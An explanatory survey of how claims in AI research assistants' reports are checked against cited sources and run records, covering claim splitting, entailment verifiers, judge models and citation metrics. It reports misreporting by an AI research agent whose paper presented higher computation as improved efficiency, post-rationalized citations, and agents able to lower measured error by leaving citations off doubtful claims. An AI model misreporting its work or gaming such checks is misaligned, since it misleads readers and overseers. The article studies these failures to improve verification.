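# Unsupported claims in AI research assistants: checking written claims against sources and executed work

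## Claims, evidence and support: the basic ideas

An AI research assistant uses a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) to search the literature, run analyses or experiments, and write up the results. The write-up looks like a human researcher's, with findings accompanied by citations or tables of results, but many of its individual claims are unsupported. Sometimes the cited source does not contain what the sentence attributes to it, and sometimes the system never did the work it describes. Finding and counting unsupported claims requires distinctions that ordinary speech blurs, especially between whether a claim is true and whether the evidence given for it supports it.

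### Two kinds of assistant

Deep research agents search many sources over many steps and return a long report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the design to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. The agent searches and fetches until it has a pool of documents D, then uses D and the user's question q to generate a report r = f(q, D). *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes much the same loop as planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing, and names OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit as commercial examples. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the company's product draws on hundreds of online sources and can cite specific sentences or passages from them. The announcement also acknowledges that the system sometimes hallucinates, or invents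 facts, and may fail to tell authoritative information from rumor.

Autonomous research agents write code, run experiments and draft papers about them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any language-model system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. An agent that only proposes hypotheses would qualify under this definition, but a paper can be checked against executed work only if the agent has run code or experiments.

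*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, the AI Scientist. It generates research ideas and discards those too close to existing papers, then runs machine-learning experiments and writes laboratory-style notes after each one. It uses the notes and plots to fill in a conference paper template section by section, and searches a database of scientific literature across twenty rounds for works to cite. An automated reviewer then grades the paper. One of its manuscripts scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Lu and colleagues list inaccurate citations and errors in carrying out experiments among the system's common failures, so its papers can make false claims about both the existing literature and their own experiments.

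### Claims and their evidence

A claim is a statement in the output that someone could check against evidence. For example, "Solar capacity in the region doubled between 2019 and 2023" is a claim, but a question like "Would you like to learn more?" is not. One sentence can contain several claims, and evaluators often split it into atomic claims, each stating one fact, before judging them.

The evidence for a claim about the literature is a span, the specific stretch of source text that the assistant offers in support. The evidence for a claim about the assistant's own work is the run record, meaning the code, configuration, logs and result files that the work left behind. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such records. Agents receive a scientific paper and a direction for a follow-up study, and must submit a new paper, the code written for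 it and the execution logs. Their instructions state that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that uses both kinds of evidence. Its reports link every statement to either a publication or a Jupyter notebook, a file that holds code together with its output.

The main difficulty in checking a claim against a span is judging whether the passage establishes it, while the main difficulty with a run record is finding the entry the claim is about. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that research on citations usually assumes a handful of passages written for human readers, whereas a run can leave thousands of machine-written entries, many of them holding the same value for different quantities. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.91 and that figure appears in forty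 places in the result files, finding it there is very weak evidence for the claim.

A claim is supported if the evidence assigned to it is enough to establish it as worded. It is unsupported if that evidence is missing, insufficient or contrary, and unverifiable if the available records do not allow anyone to decide, as when an agent has kept no logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues warn against assuming that unsupported or unverifiable claims are false, because human annotators could trace most of the numbers that the team's automatic checker had failed to verify.

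Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a test for text in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A passage P supports a sentence s if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s". Their example sentence is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". An encyclopedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports this sentence, even if it doesn't state his age. The test doesn't assess whether P is correct, because Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality to be measured separately.

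### True, supported, faithful, derived

Take an invented example in which a deep research agent writes "The Arnel dam began generating power in 1962" and cites an engineering history. The sentence is true if the dam did begin generating power that year. It is supported if the cited passage establishes the date. It is faithful to the given sources if the documents the agent retrieved, taken together, back it, regardless of which ones the agent cited. It is derived from the cited source if the agent wrote "1962" because of that passage. A sentence can have some of these properties without the others, as a few variations on the example show.

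| What happened | True | Supported | Faithful | Derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dam started up in 1962, the history gives that date, and the agent took it from there | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The dam started up in 1962, but no retrieved document gives the date; the agent reproduced it from its training data | yes | no | no | no |
| The dam started up in 1962; the history omits the date, but a newspaper article in the pool has it | yes | no | yes | no |
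| The dam started up in 1964; the history misprints the year as 1962, and the agent copied it | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The dam started up in 1962 and the history gives that date, but the agent produced it from training data and attached the citation afterwards | yes | yes | yes | no |

Where the date comes only from training data, the claim is true but unsupported. A reader who follows the citation finds no support for the claim and cannot tell it from an invention. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a real example in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. A news story mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The green jacket goes to the Masters champion, but the story does not explain this, so annotators who know the custom may well judge the sentence differently from those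 who don't. Ding and colleagues therefore created a separate label for claims that follow from the document only with outside knowledge.

The misprint produces the opposite case, a claim that is supported but false. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a bogus recipe for a cow-egg omelette, which a model summarizes faithfully if it conveys all the steps. Comparing a claim with its source won't catch this kind of error, so somebody has to judge the source.

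Derivation is the hardest of the four to observe, because the finished text can look identical whether or not the model drew the claim from the source it cites. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the practice of having a model answer from retrieved documents. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document. It may have used that document, or it may have produced the answer from training and then attached a document that happened to match, which they call post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) induced post-rationalization experimentally in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. They then copied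 four words of that answer into the plot summary of an unrelated Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, though the Ledger article was still available. *ProvenAI* (2026) instead removes a source and checks whether the answer or its citations change. Derivation matters little to a reader who opens every citation, since a passage that establishes the claim does so however the model came to cite it. It matters more to someone who checks a few citations and trusts the rest as a record of where the answer came from.

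Papers define these terms differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world, but notes that some researchers take the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes the two words equivalent. Wallat and colleagues use "citation faithfulness" only where the source both supports the statement and causally influenced it. In the evaluation by Mitchener and colleagues, the label "Supported" is closer to a measure of truth than of support. Expert scientists applied it to a statement if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find backing for it in the literature, and they did not see the code or papers that the assistant had cited.

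### Why tracing has become the bottleneck

A human analyst can answer questions about a report, but an agent's report often reaches people who never see the code, logs or intermediate files, and it may have taken only minutes to produce. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main effort of research therefore shifts to the reader, who has to trace the claims. Reading the report is quick, but it is slow to find out which passage supports each sentence, what evidence the agent passed over and where its sources conflict. A list of references is not enough to resolve these questions, since a reference can be real and on topic without establishing the claim. Nor is a log of the agent's actions, which records the searches and the code that ran but does not link conclusions to the evidence for them.

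Rasheed and colleagues take their main case from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist. The system's goal was to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks while maintaining accuracy. Its experiments increased both accuracy and computation, but its manuscript presented the result as improved training efficiency. The evaluators worked out what had happened by rereading the code and following the logs by hand. Rasheed and colleagues estimate that this took hours of expert time, comparable to doing the research manually.

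Rasheed and colleagues call a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the output, the cited sources and a structured record that links each claim to its evidence. An agent fails this standard if reviewers have to rerun experiments or reconstruct its reasoning from logs. Rasheed and colleagues propose to measure how many claims have a complete trail back to sources, how often the cited source entails the claim, how many conflicts between sources the report discloses, and how many minutes an expert needs per claim. They argue that readers will still need the links when larger models write correct text, because without them readers cannot know that it is correct.

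The standard is less strict than it sounds, because in the AI Scientist case it compares checking with the effort a person would need to do the same research. Hardly any human check could meet it if "effort to generate" meant the machine's minutes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* is also a position paper, and it proposes timing studies of expert readers but doesn't report one. Its central observation still holds despite both limitations. Checking a report with two hundred cited claims requires two hundred lookups and comparisons, and making the report easier to write doesn't reduce that number.

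### The tools for judging support

Because tracing by hand is slow, researchers try to give the task to a verifier, which may be a program or another language model. Most such checks are based on textual entailment. A passage entails a sentence if someone who accepts the passage would ordinarily have to accept the sentence as well. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes the three usual categories of entailment, contradiction and neutral. In logical notation, a document D implies the sentence s (D ⊨ s), implies its negation (D ⊨ ¬s), or does neither. A passage can be about the same subject as a sentence without entailing it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, which cites a calculus textbook.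 The textbook page is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it contradicts the claim because it defines them as infinite sums.

A judge model is a language model that receives a claim, its evidence and written instructions, and returns a verdict. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses typical instructions. The judge receives a source document and one sentence from a summary, and must mark the sentence faithful only if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. If in doubt, it must answer "not faithful". An instruction to give the benefit of the doubt could change how many sentences the same judge marks faithful in the same texts.

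Evaluators measure how good a judge is by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts they treat as correct and usually obtain from people. Careful labeling takes a lot of work. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, two annotators labeled and reviewed the sentences, five judge models flagged possible errors, and the annotators then rechecked the flagged cases. Human labels can still be wrong. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared its author's labels with a judge's on small samples and found that agreement fell after a new verdict was added to the instructions, but several of the disagreements were the author's own errors. The paper concludes that agreement under one set of instructions does not predict agreement under the next. Some studies don't use human labels. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, for example, takes its reference verdicts on relevance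 and support from a council of six judge models.

The usual scores are easiest to follow on an invented example, in which a verifier goes through 100 claims with gold labels.

| | Gold label: supported | Gold label: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 76 | 10 |
| Verifier rejects | 4 | 10 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported, 76 of 86, or 88%. Recall is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepted, 76 of 80, or 95%. Specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejected, 10 of 20, or 50%. When most claims are supported, a verifier can score well on precision and recall while accepting half of the unsupported claims. Precision and recall also depend on which kind of claim the evaluator wants to detect. If the aim is to catch unsupported claims, precision is the share of rejected claims that are unsupported, 10 of 14, or 71%, and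 recall is the share of unsupported claims that were rejected, 50%.

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement expected by chance. The verifier and the gold labels agree on 86 of the 100 claims. But the verifier accepts 86% of claims and the gold labels mark 80% as supported, so verdicts assigned at random in those proportions would agree 0.86 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.20 = 71.6% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which is here (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. A verifier that accepted every claim would agree with these gold labels 80% of the time but have a kappa of zero. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports both plain kappa and a weighted version for ordered verdicts, which counts confusing "fully supported" with "not supported" as a worse error than confusing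 either with "partially supported". Neither version shows whether a verifier is too lenient or too harsh.

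## Dividing a report into checkable claims

Before checking a report, evaluators have to decide what counts as one claim. They mostly use one of four units: the whole sentence, the atomic claim, the claim-citation pair (a statement together with one source it cites) or the single reported number. The choice of unit can change the measured error rate of the same text. Suppose a deep research agent writes this about an imaginary drug trial: "The Harlow trial enrolled 412 patients at nine hospitals [7], was double-blind and cut relapses by 30% [8]." The two sources confirm everything except that the trial was double-blind. According to source 8, the patients knew which treatment they were getting.

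| Unit | What the evaluator checks | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | the whole sentence | 1 of 1 |
| Claim-citation pair | patients and hospitals against source 7; blinding and relapses against source 8 | 1 of 2 |
| Atomic claim | 412 patients; nine hospitals; double-blind; 30% fewer relapses | 1 of 4 |
| Number | 412; nine; 30% | 0 of 3 |

Counting sentences suits a reader who wants to know which ones are safe to quote, but a sentence with one error counts the same as a wholly invented one. Counting atomic claims shows where the error is, but gives the number of hospitals as much weight as the effect of the drug. Checking numbers suits tables of experimental results but misses errors in words. The count of pairs depends on where the agent puts its citations. If both citations came at the end of the sentence, a strict evaluator would check the whole sentence against each source, and both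 pairs would fail.

### Splitting sentences into atomic claims

Many current splitting methods reuse or adapt the prompt from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model drafted the list of atomic facts in each biography, human annotators revised it, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score of a response y, with atomic facts A and knowledge source C, is

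f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A).

A system's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in its responses, across the prompts it answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a single verdict on each sentence would have hidden. In one illustration, two texts score 66.7% and 10.0%, but an all-or-nothing judgment would give both zero.

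The formula assumes that every fact matters equally, that nobody would dispute whether C supports a fact, and that C doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions fit biographies checked against Wikipedia far better than reports on a contested medical literature. The score also ignores omissions, so a system can raise it by writing less.

It is also unclear when a claim is atomic. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) split the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban into one claim per state, but an evaluator could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split one sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy into 15 claims by hand, with separate claims for the day, month and year.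 Their automated method found eight.

### Claims that stand alone, and statements that need no evidence

A claim extracted from its sentence can lose the context that fixed its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views on a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is understandable on its own, but a verifier might find that Smith opposes regulating health care and reject it, even though that evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence.

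Claimify tries to prevent this in three stages. A model first removes content that nobody could verify. It then looks for ambiguity and checks whether readers would agree on one interpretation given the surrounding text. If they would not, Claimify discards the entire sentence, including any clear parts. Finally, it splits what remains into claims and adds missing context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

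To test whether a claim has kept enough context, Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version with as much context as possible, search for evidence for each version, and compare the verdicts. With Google searches, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, slightly less than the 12% to 13% for three other methods. Some verdicts may have differed because of the searches rather than the wording.

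The methods differ more in which sentences they leave out. Human annotators judged that 63% of the sentences in a set of 396 chatbot answers contained a factual claim. DnD and SAFE, which have no instructions for handling the other sentences, extracted claims from more than 90% of them. VeriScore, which looks only for verifiable claims, almost never extracted claims from those sentences, but it missed a third of the sentences that did contain a claim. Claimify found 94% of the factual sentences and correctly skipped 88% of the others. Metropolitansky and Larson's sample for checking whether claims followed from their source sentences included 7,420 claims from VeriScore, 12,406 from Claimify, 22,786 from SAFE and 27,717 from DnD.

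Some filters go further and drop claims that are factual but need no citation. *SciClaims* (2025), a system for biomedical text, prompts the model to extract claims that add information and to avoid common knowledge. But a doctor and a patient would differ on what counts as common knowledge. How irrelevant statements are treated can matter just as much. Min and colleagues' annotators marked some facts as unrelated to the person in question, often because PerplexityAI had copied stray search results, and these facts counted against the score. Leaving them out would have raised PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives irrelevant and unverifiable claims their own labels, but it also counts only claims labeled "supported" as support.

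### How splitting changes the scores

Wanner and colleagues ran several splitting methods on the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models, and kept the rest of the FActScore procedure fixed. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average score from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of the range in scores came from one method, which built claims from a grammatical analysis of each sentence and produced oddities such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Average scores stayed between 33.0% and 35.3% for the methods that prompted a model to do the splitting, even though some produced twice as many claims as others. The grammar-based method ranked GPT-4 third, behind ChatGPT and a version of the open model Alpaca, while every other method ranked it first.

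A splitter can also hide errors. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that if the splitter alters a false statement while extracting it, the new claim may be true, and the text gets credit for a fact it never stated. This seems to be rare with recent models. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One misstated the original and 13 made no sense without their context, but the claims came from only 15 responses.

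Splitting also affects how often the verifier is right. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. On claims from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised the score of a weak verifier, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%. Smaller claims are easier to judge, but each one is another chance for the splitter, the search or the verifier to fail. If a verifier judges each part correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge every part of a sentence split into four correctly only 81% of the time. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the stronger verifier, found almost no change in accuracy when GPT-4 judged the parts separately, at two to four times the cost.

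Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer another explanation for the mixed results. They split 399 complex claims from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and annotators picked out the evidence for each part. Splitting helped when the model received each part next to its own evidence. When the same block of evidence was repeated after every part, splitting did not help and often made results worse. A checker of a cited report therefore has to find the right passage for each atomic claim, because giving the model the whole source each time may waste the effort of splitting.

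Leaving claims whole has a drawback too. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its verifier tended to accept a multi-part claim on evidence for only some of the parts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that a fixed splitting rule works poorly on text in which some sentences contain many more facts than others, and trains a model to decide how far to split. Splitting is therefore still useful for locating errors, but it may not make verdicts more accurate, especially with a strong verifier.

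### Claims without a citation

Many checks of research reports cover only sentences with a citation marker. An agent can therefore lower its measured error rate by leaving citations off doubtful sentences. Two benchmarks address this problem in different ways.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, extract atomic claims from the entire report and sort them into six types.

| Type | Kind of claim | Checked against a source |
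|---|---|---|
| A | has its own citation | yes |
| B | relies on a citation earlier in the same section | yes |
| C | relies on a citation in a previous section | yes |
| D | recaps the report, as in a summary or conclusion | no |
| E | needs no citation, such as common knowledge | no |
| F | needs a source but has none | no |

For types B and C, a model identifies the earlier sentences that a claim depends on and assigns their citations to the claim. If a report cites a study for the efficiency of a solar cell and then states "This improvement is due to the layered structure", the checker looks for that explanation in the same study.

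The procedure depends on the model sorting the claims correctly. People had extracted 728 claims from two reports, and the most accurate setup found 92% of them. It was much weaker at assigning types, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 69 out of 100. For 131 claims of types B and C that the model had sorted correctly, about 71% of the citations it recovered were correct. A mistake at this stage can send the verifier to the wrong source or remove a claim from checking.

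Leaving type F claims unchecked is an odd gap in a benchmark meant to cover uncited claims, because these claims most need checking. They only lower evidence coverage, a separate measure of the share of all claims that belong to types A to C. Harmless recaps lower it just as much. Deep research systems scored between 6.0 and 7.1 out of 10 for "information integrity", while models without web search stayed below 2.3. That score combines claim support with features of the references, such as their reliability and variety, so a 7 does not mean that sources supported 70% of the claims.

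*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) checks cited statements against their sources and uncited statements against the web. The team turned 100 published survey papers into research questions and collected reports in July 2025. For each cited statement, a model fetches the linked page, picks the most relevant passage and judges whether the statement agrees with it. For uncited statements, *ReportBench* first removes common knowledge and anything that the report's references already cover. Two Gemini models with web access then judge each remaining statement three times each, and the majority of the six verdicts determines the result.

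| | Cited statements per report | Match their source | Uncited statements per report | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88.2 | 78.9% | 38.9 | 95.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 96.2 | 72.9% | 49.6 | 92.2% |

Cited and uncited statements were judged by different standards, so the results don't show that the agents were more reliable when they cited nothing. A cited statement has to agree with the page it cites, while an uncited one passes if the judges find it correct using anything on the web. One of OpenAI's statements credited "Kulkarni et al." with a method for training models to write database queries. The cited paper describes such a method, but Kulkarni is not among its authors. An uncited statement that passes may be true but unsupported. If uncited statements counted as unsupported, the supported share for OpenAI's reports would fall from 79% to about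 55%.

### Hedges, comparisons, absences and conclusions

Hedged statements are easy to distort. If an agent writes "Early trials suggest that the drug may reduce relapses" and the splitter returns "The drug reduces relapses", the verifier judges a stronger claim than the agent made. *CREDENCE* (2026) therefore requires its splitter to keep reporting verbs such as "suggest". Some cautious sentences have little content to check. Hu and colleagues give the example of a prediction that a fighter jet's success will depend on factors such as its performance in combat. FActScore's splitter turned this into three claims, while VeriScore's dropped it. Either choice is defensible because almost no evidence could contradict the sentence, but the three claims would probably pass and raise the report's score.

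When a comparison is split into separate claims, each claim can be correct even though the comparison is wrong. For example, "The new drug cut relapses more than the old one" might become "The new drug cut relapses by 30%" and "The old drug cut relapses by 20%". Sources could support both figures even if the trials had studied such different patients that the comparison was meaningless. Hu and colleagues list lost comparative and causal links among the common splitting errors. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims involving numbers, found comparisons especially hard and reported a large gain from splitting. But in *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, because some questions led the model away from the main point. That system already generated several lines of reasoning for each claim, which covered the claim's different aspects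 without splitting it. A cautious evaluator would keep the comparison as a separate claim alongside the two figures.

"No study has found that the drug causes liver damage" is a single atomic claim, but usually no passage establishes it unless a literature review states it outright. Otherwise the evidence is what the agent searched for, where it searched, and what the search returned. A checker that compares claims only with cited pages has no access to this evidence. Min and colleagues' data contain a related case, a statement that little information is available about the writer Zamfir Arbore. The annotators marked it as not supported, and Min and colleagues later classed it as irrelevant. However, they did treat the lack of a mention as evidence against a claim when a biography said the actress Julia Faye appeared in the film *Cleopatra*. They counted this as an error because her Wikipedia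 page and the film's did not mention each other.

A paragraph's conclusion, such as "These trials justify wider use of the drug", may not be checked at all. Han and colleagues count conclusions as type D recaps, and Claimify treats interpretations added by the writer as unverifiable. Skipping a conclusion does no harm if it only repeats claims the evaluator has already checked. But if it goes beyond them, the evaluator misses what may be the paragraph's most important sentence, and there may be no single source passage to compare it with.

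## When a passage supports a claim

An evaluator who has divided a report into claims still needs a rule for deciding whether a passage establishes one of them. A common starting point is the "according to" test from Rashkin and colleagues, who call a sentence that passes it "attributable to identified sources". Their full definition has four conditions:

1. The system supplies specific parts P of some body of text along with the sentence s.
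2. A reader can tell what s means in its context.
3. That meaning is a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only the time at which it applies.
4. An ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s", with s written out as the standalone proposition.

The definition requires a standalone proposition because a sentence often lacks the context needed to test it. "He was 25 years old" could be about anyone, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" leaves out when. An annotator has to judge the complete version, in which Harrison is 25 at the release of *Wonderwall Music*. In Rashkin and colleagues' experiments, annotators first decided whether they understood an output without seeing its source, because readers who can see the source tend to fill in missing context. They then accepted the output only if the source supported all of its information.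 They rejected any output with misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail.

People can still disagree about what an "ordinary listener" would accept. Suppose a passage gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the listener has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. Rashkin and colleagues let the evaluator choose how confident the listener must be.

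### Full support, partial support and contradiction

An agent might cite any of these five passages for the claim "The Harlow trial was double-blind and cut relapses by 30%", which is about the imaginary drug trial.

| Passage about the Harlow trial | Relation to the claim |
|---|---|
| "Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the drug. Relapses fell by 30%." | full support |
| "Relapses fell by 30%." | partial support, with nothing on blinding |
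| "The trial tested whether the drug prevents relapses." | right topic, but insufficient |
| "Patients knew which treatment they were getting." | contradiction |
| "Patients knew which treatment they were getting. Relapses fell by 30%." | support for one part, contradiction of the other |

Only the passage in the top row passes the "according to" test, which has two outcomes. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) uses four labels: supports, contradicts, missing evidence and mixed evidence. By its definitions, a passage that omits the blinding and one that only describes the trial's purpose are both missing evidence. A writer should correct a contradicted claim but may only need a better source for one with missing evidence. Mixed evidence is the hardest to recognize. On claims from three fact-checking collections, the paper's model correctly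 labeled 502 of 622 contradictions but only 44 of 192 mixed cases.

Some scales are more lenient than their labels suggest. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-level scale adapted from LongCite, an earlier project on citations in long documents. On this scale, a statement is "fully supported" if the source backs most of its information, so a sentence with one wrong detail could get the top mark and still fail Rashkin and colleagues' test. "Partially supported" applies whether the source omits the rest of the statement or contradicts it.

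Automated verifiers often mistake a passage on the right topic for one that supports the claim. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), which presents a method for checking text that a model wrote in several steps, describes a claim that a character named Charlie is eager to reunite with "her husband Harry". The evidence showed that she was looking forward to seeing Harry, and the model inferred that they were married. Another claim credited "NATO and its member states" with supplying weapons to Ukraine. The evidence covered only the member states, and the model accepted the claim even though its own reasoning had mentioned the gap.

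The opposite error occurs when the verifier checks a claim against too little of the page. A claim that sales of Nike clothing had fallen in North America failed because the model had selected the sentence about the fall but not the heading "North America" several lines above it.

### Citation recall and citation precision

A sentence may cite several passages that support it only in combination. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to score such sentences automatically as part of ALCE, a benchmark that requires systems to answer questions with citations to 100-word passages. The verifier is an entailment model φ, which returns φ(P, s) = 1 if the text P entails the sentence s, and 0 otherwise.

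Let C be all the passages that s cites, joined together. The citation recall of s is 1 if s has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise. Its average over the sentences in an answer is the share that their citations fully support, which is different from the recall of a verifier.

Citation precision looks for citations that contribute nothing. ALCE calls a citation c "irrelevant" if both of these hold:

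- φ(c, s) = 0, so c does not support the sentence alone;
- φ(C without c, s) = 1, so the remaining citations support it anyway.

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise, its precision is 0. The answer's precision score is the average over all its citations.

Suppose the sentence about the Harlow trial cites three passages. Passage A describes the trial's purpose, B establishes that it was double-blind, and C reports the 30% fall in relapses. Together they entail the sentence, so its recall is 1. The evaluator then checks the citations one by one.

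| Citation | Supports the sentence alone? | Do the other two support it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | 0 |
| B | no | no | 1 |
| C | no | no | 1 |

Passage A is redundant, so the sentence has a precision of 2/3. A citation that fully supports a sentence by itself never counts as irrelevant, even if other citations also fully support it. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because human writers often cite more than one source for an important claim.

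The rule works badly when citations partly overlap. If passage A also reported the 30% fall, the sentence would have better evidence, but its precision would drop to 1/3. A would still count as irrelevant because B and C suffice, and C would now count as irrelevant too because A and B suffice. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method wrongly penalizes partial support. They contrast it with a 2023 study of generative search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, who asked human judges whether each citation supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all. Under that study's rule, a partially supporting citation counts as precise if the citations together fully support the sentence and none does so alone, so A, B and C would all pass. Gao and colleagues found no model at the time that could reliably recognize partial support. When they compared ALCE with human judgments, it agreed with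 them on 85% of sentences for recall and 78% of citations for precision. The human judges accepted about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant.

An answer can score high on both citation recall and citation precision and still be poor. Gao and colleagues tried using the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer, with a citation to that result. Recall and precision were both 98.7%, but the text contained less than half as many of the expected answers as ChatGPT's did.

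The models in these experiments are long out of date, but later work still builds on the measures. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines precision P and recall R into a citation F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.8 for the sentence with one redundant citation. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores the same systems with ALCE's formulas and with a revised version. One GPT-3.5 setup had a precision of 39.5% by ALCE's formula and 72.3% by the revised one, so a precision score is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

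Hirsch and colleagues keep citation recall, but they first ask a model whether each sentence needs a citation, whereas ALCE assumes that every sentence does. They also use the claim types from *DEER* to credit a sentence with citations that appear elsewhere in the report but clearly apply to that sentence.

### Working links, relevant pages and supporting pages

A citation can fail because the link does not work, the page is irrelevant, or the page is relevant but does not support the claim. Links are the easiest to check. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the links in answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek into valid, unverifiable, hallucinated and dead. Only 1% to 2% were hallucinated, so a check for invented links would find little wrong with these answers.

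Relevance is also a weak test of support. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model was asked how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. It attached citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which told the user almost nothing new, but none to "three months", the answer. Even if every citation led to a working page about the right book, the reader would have nothing to check the answer against. Such citations can also raise a score that averages over all citations.

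Checking whether a page supports a claim requires comparing the two texts. ALCE's precision metric is based on this comparison, although its label "irrelevant" suggests that it checks the topic. Passage A in the example is about the right trial but still counts as irrelevant.

### Citations added after the fact

Some systems write an answer first and look for citations afterwards. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions without any documents, then cited the closest of 100 retrieved passages for each sentence. On ambiguous factual questions, these answers were almost as correct as those ChatGPT wrote when given passages, but their citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% for the answers written with passages. Many of the sentences were correct but did not resemble any of the retrieved passages.

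Adding citations afterwards can work much better if the model had the passages while writing the answer. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an adapter, a small add-on to a language model, that adds citations to finished answers. Its developers removed the citations from answers by the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and had the adapter add new ones. On ALCE, Llama's own citations had an F1 score of 59.7 and the adapter's had 59.8. The adapter did not write the answers, so a good ALCE score cannot show which passage a claim came from.

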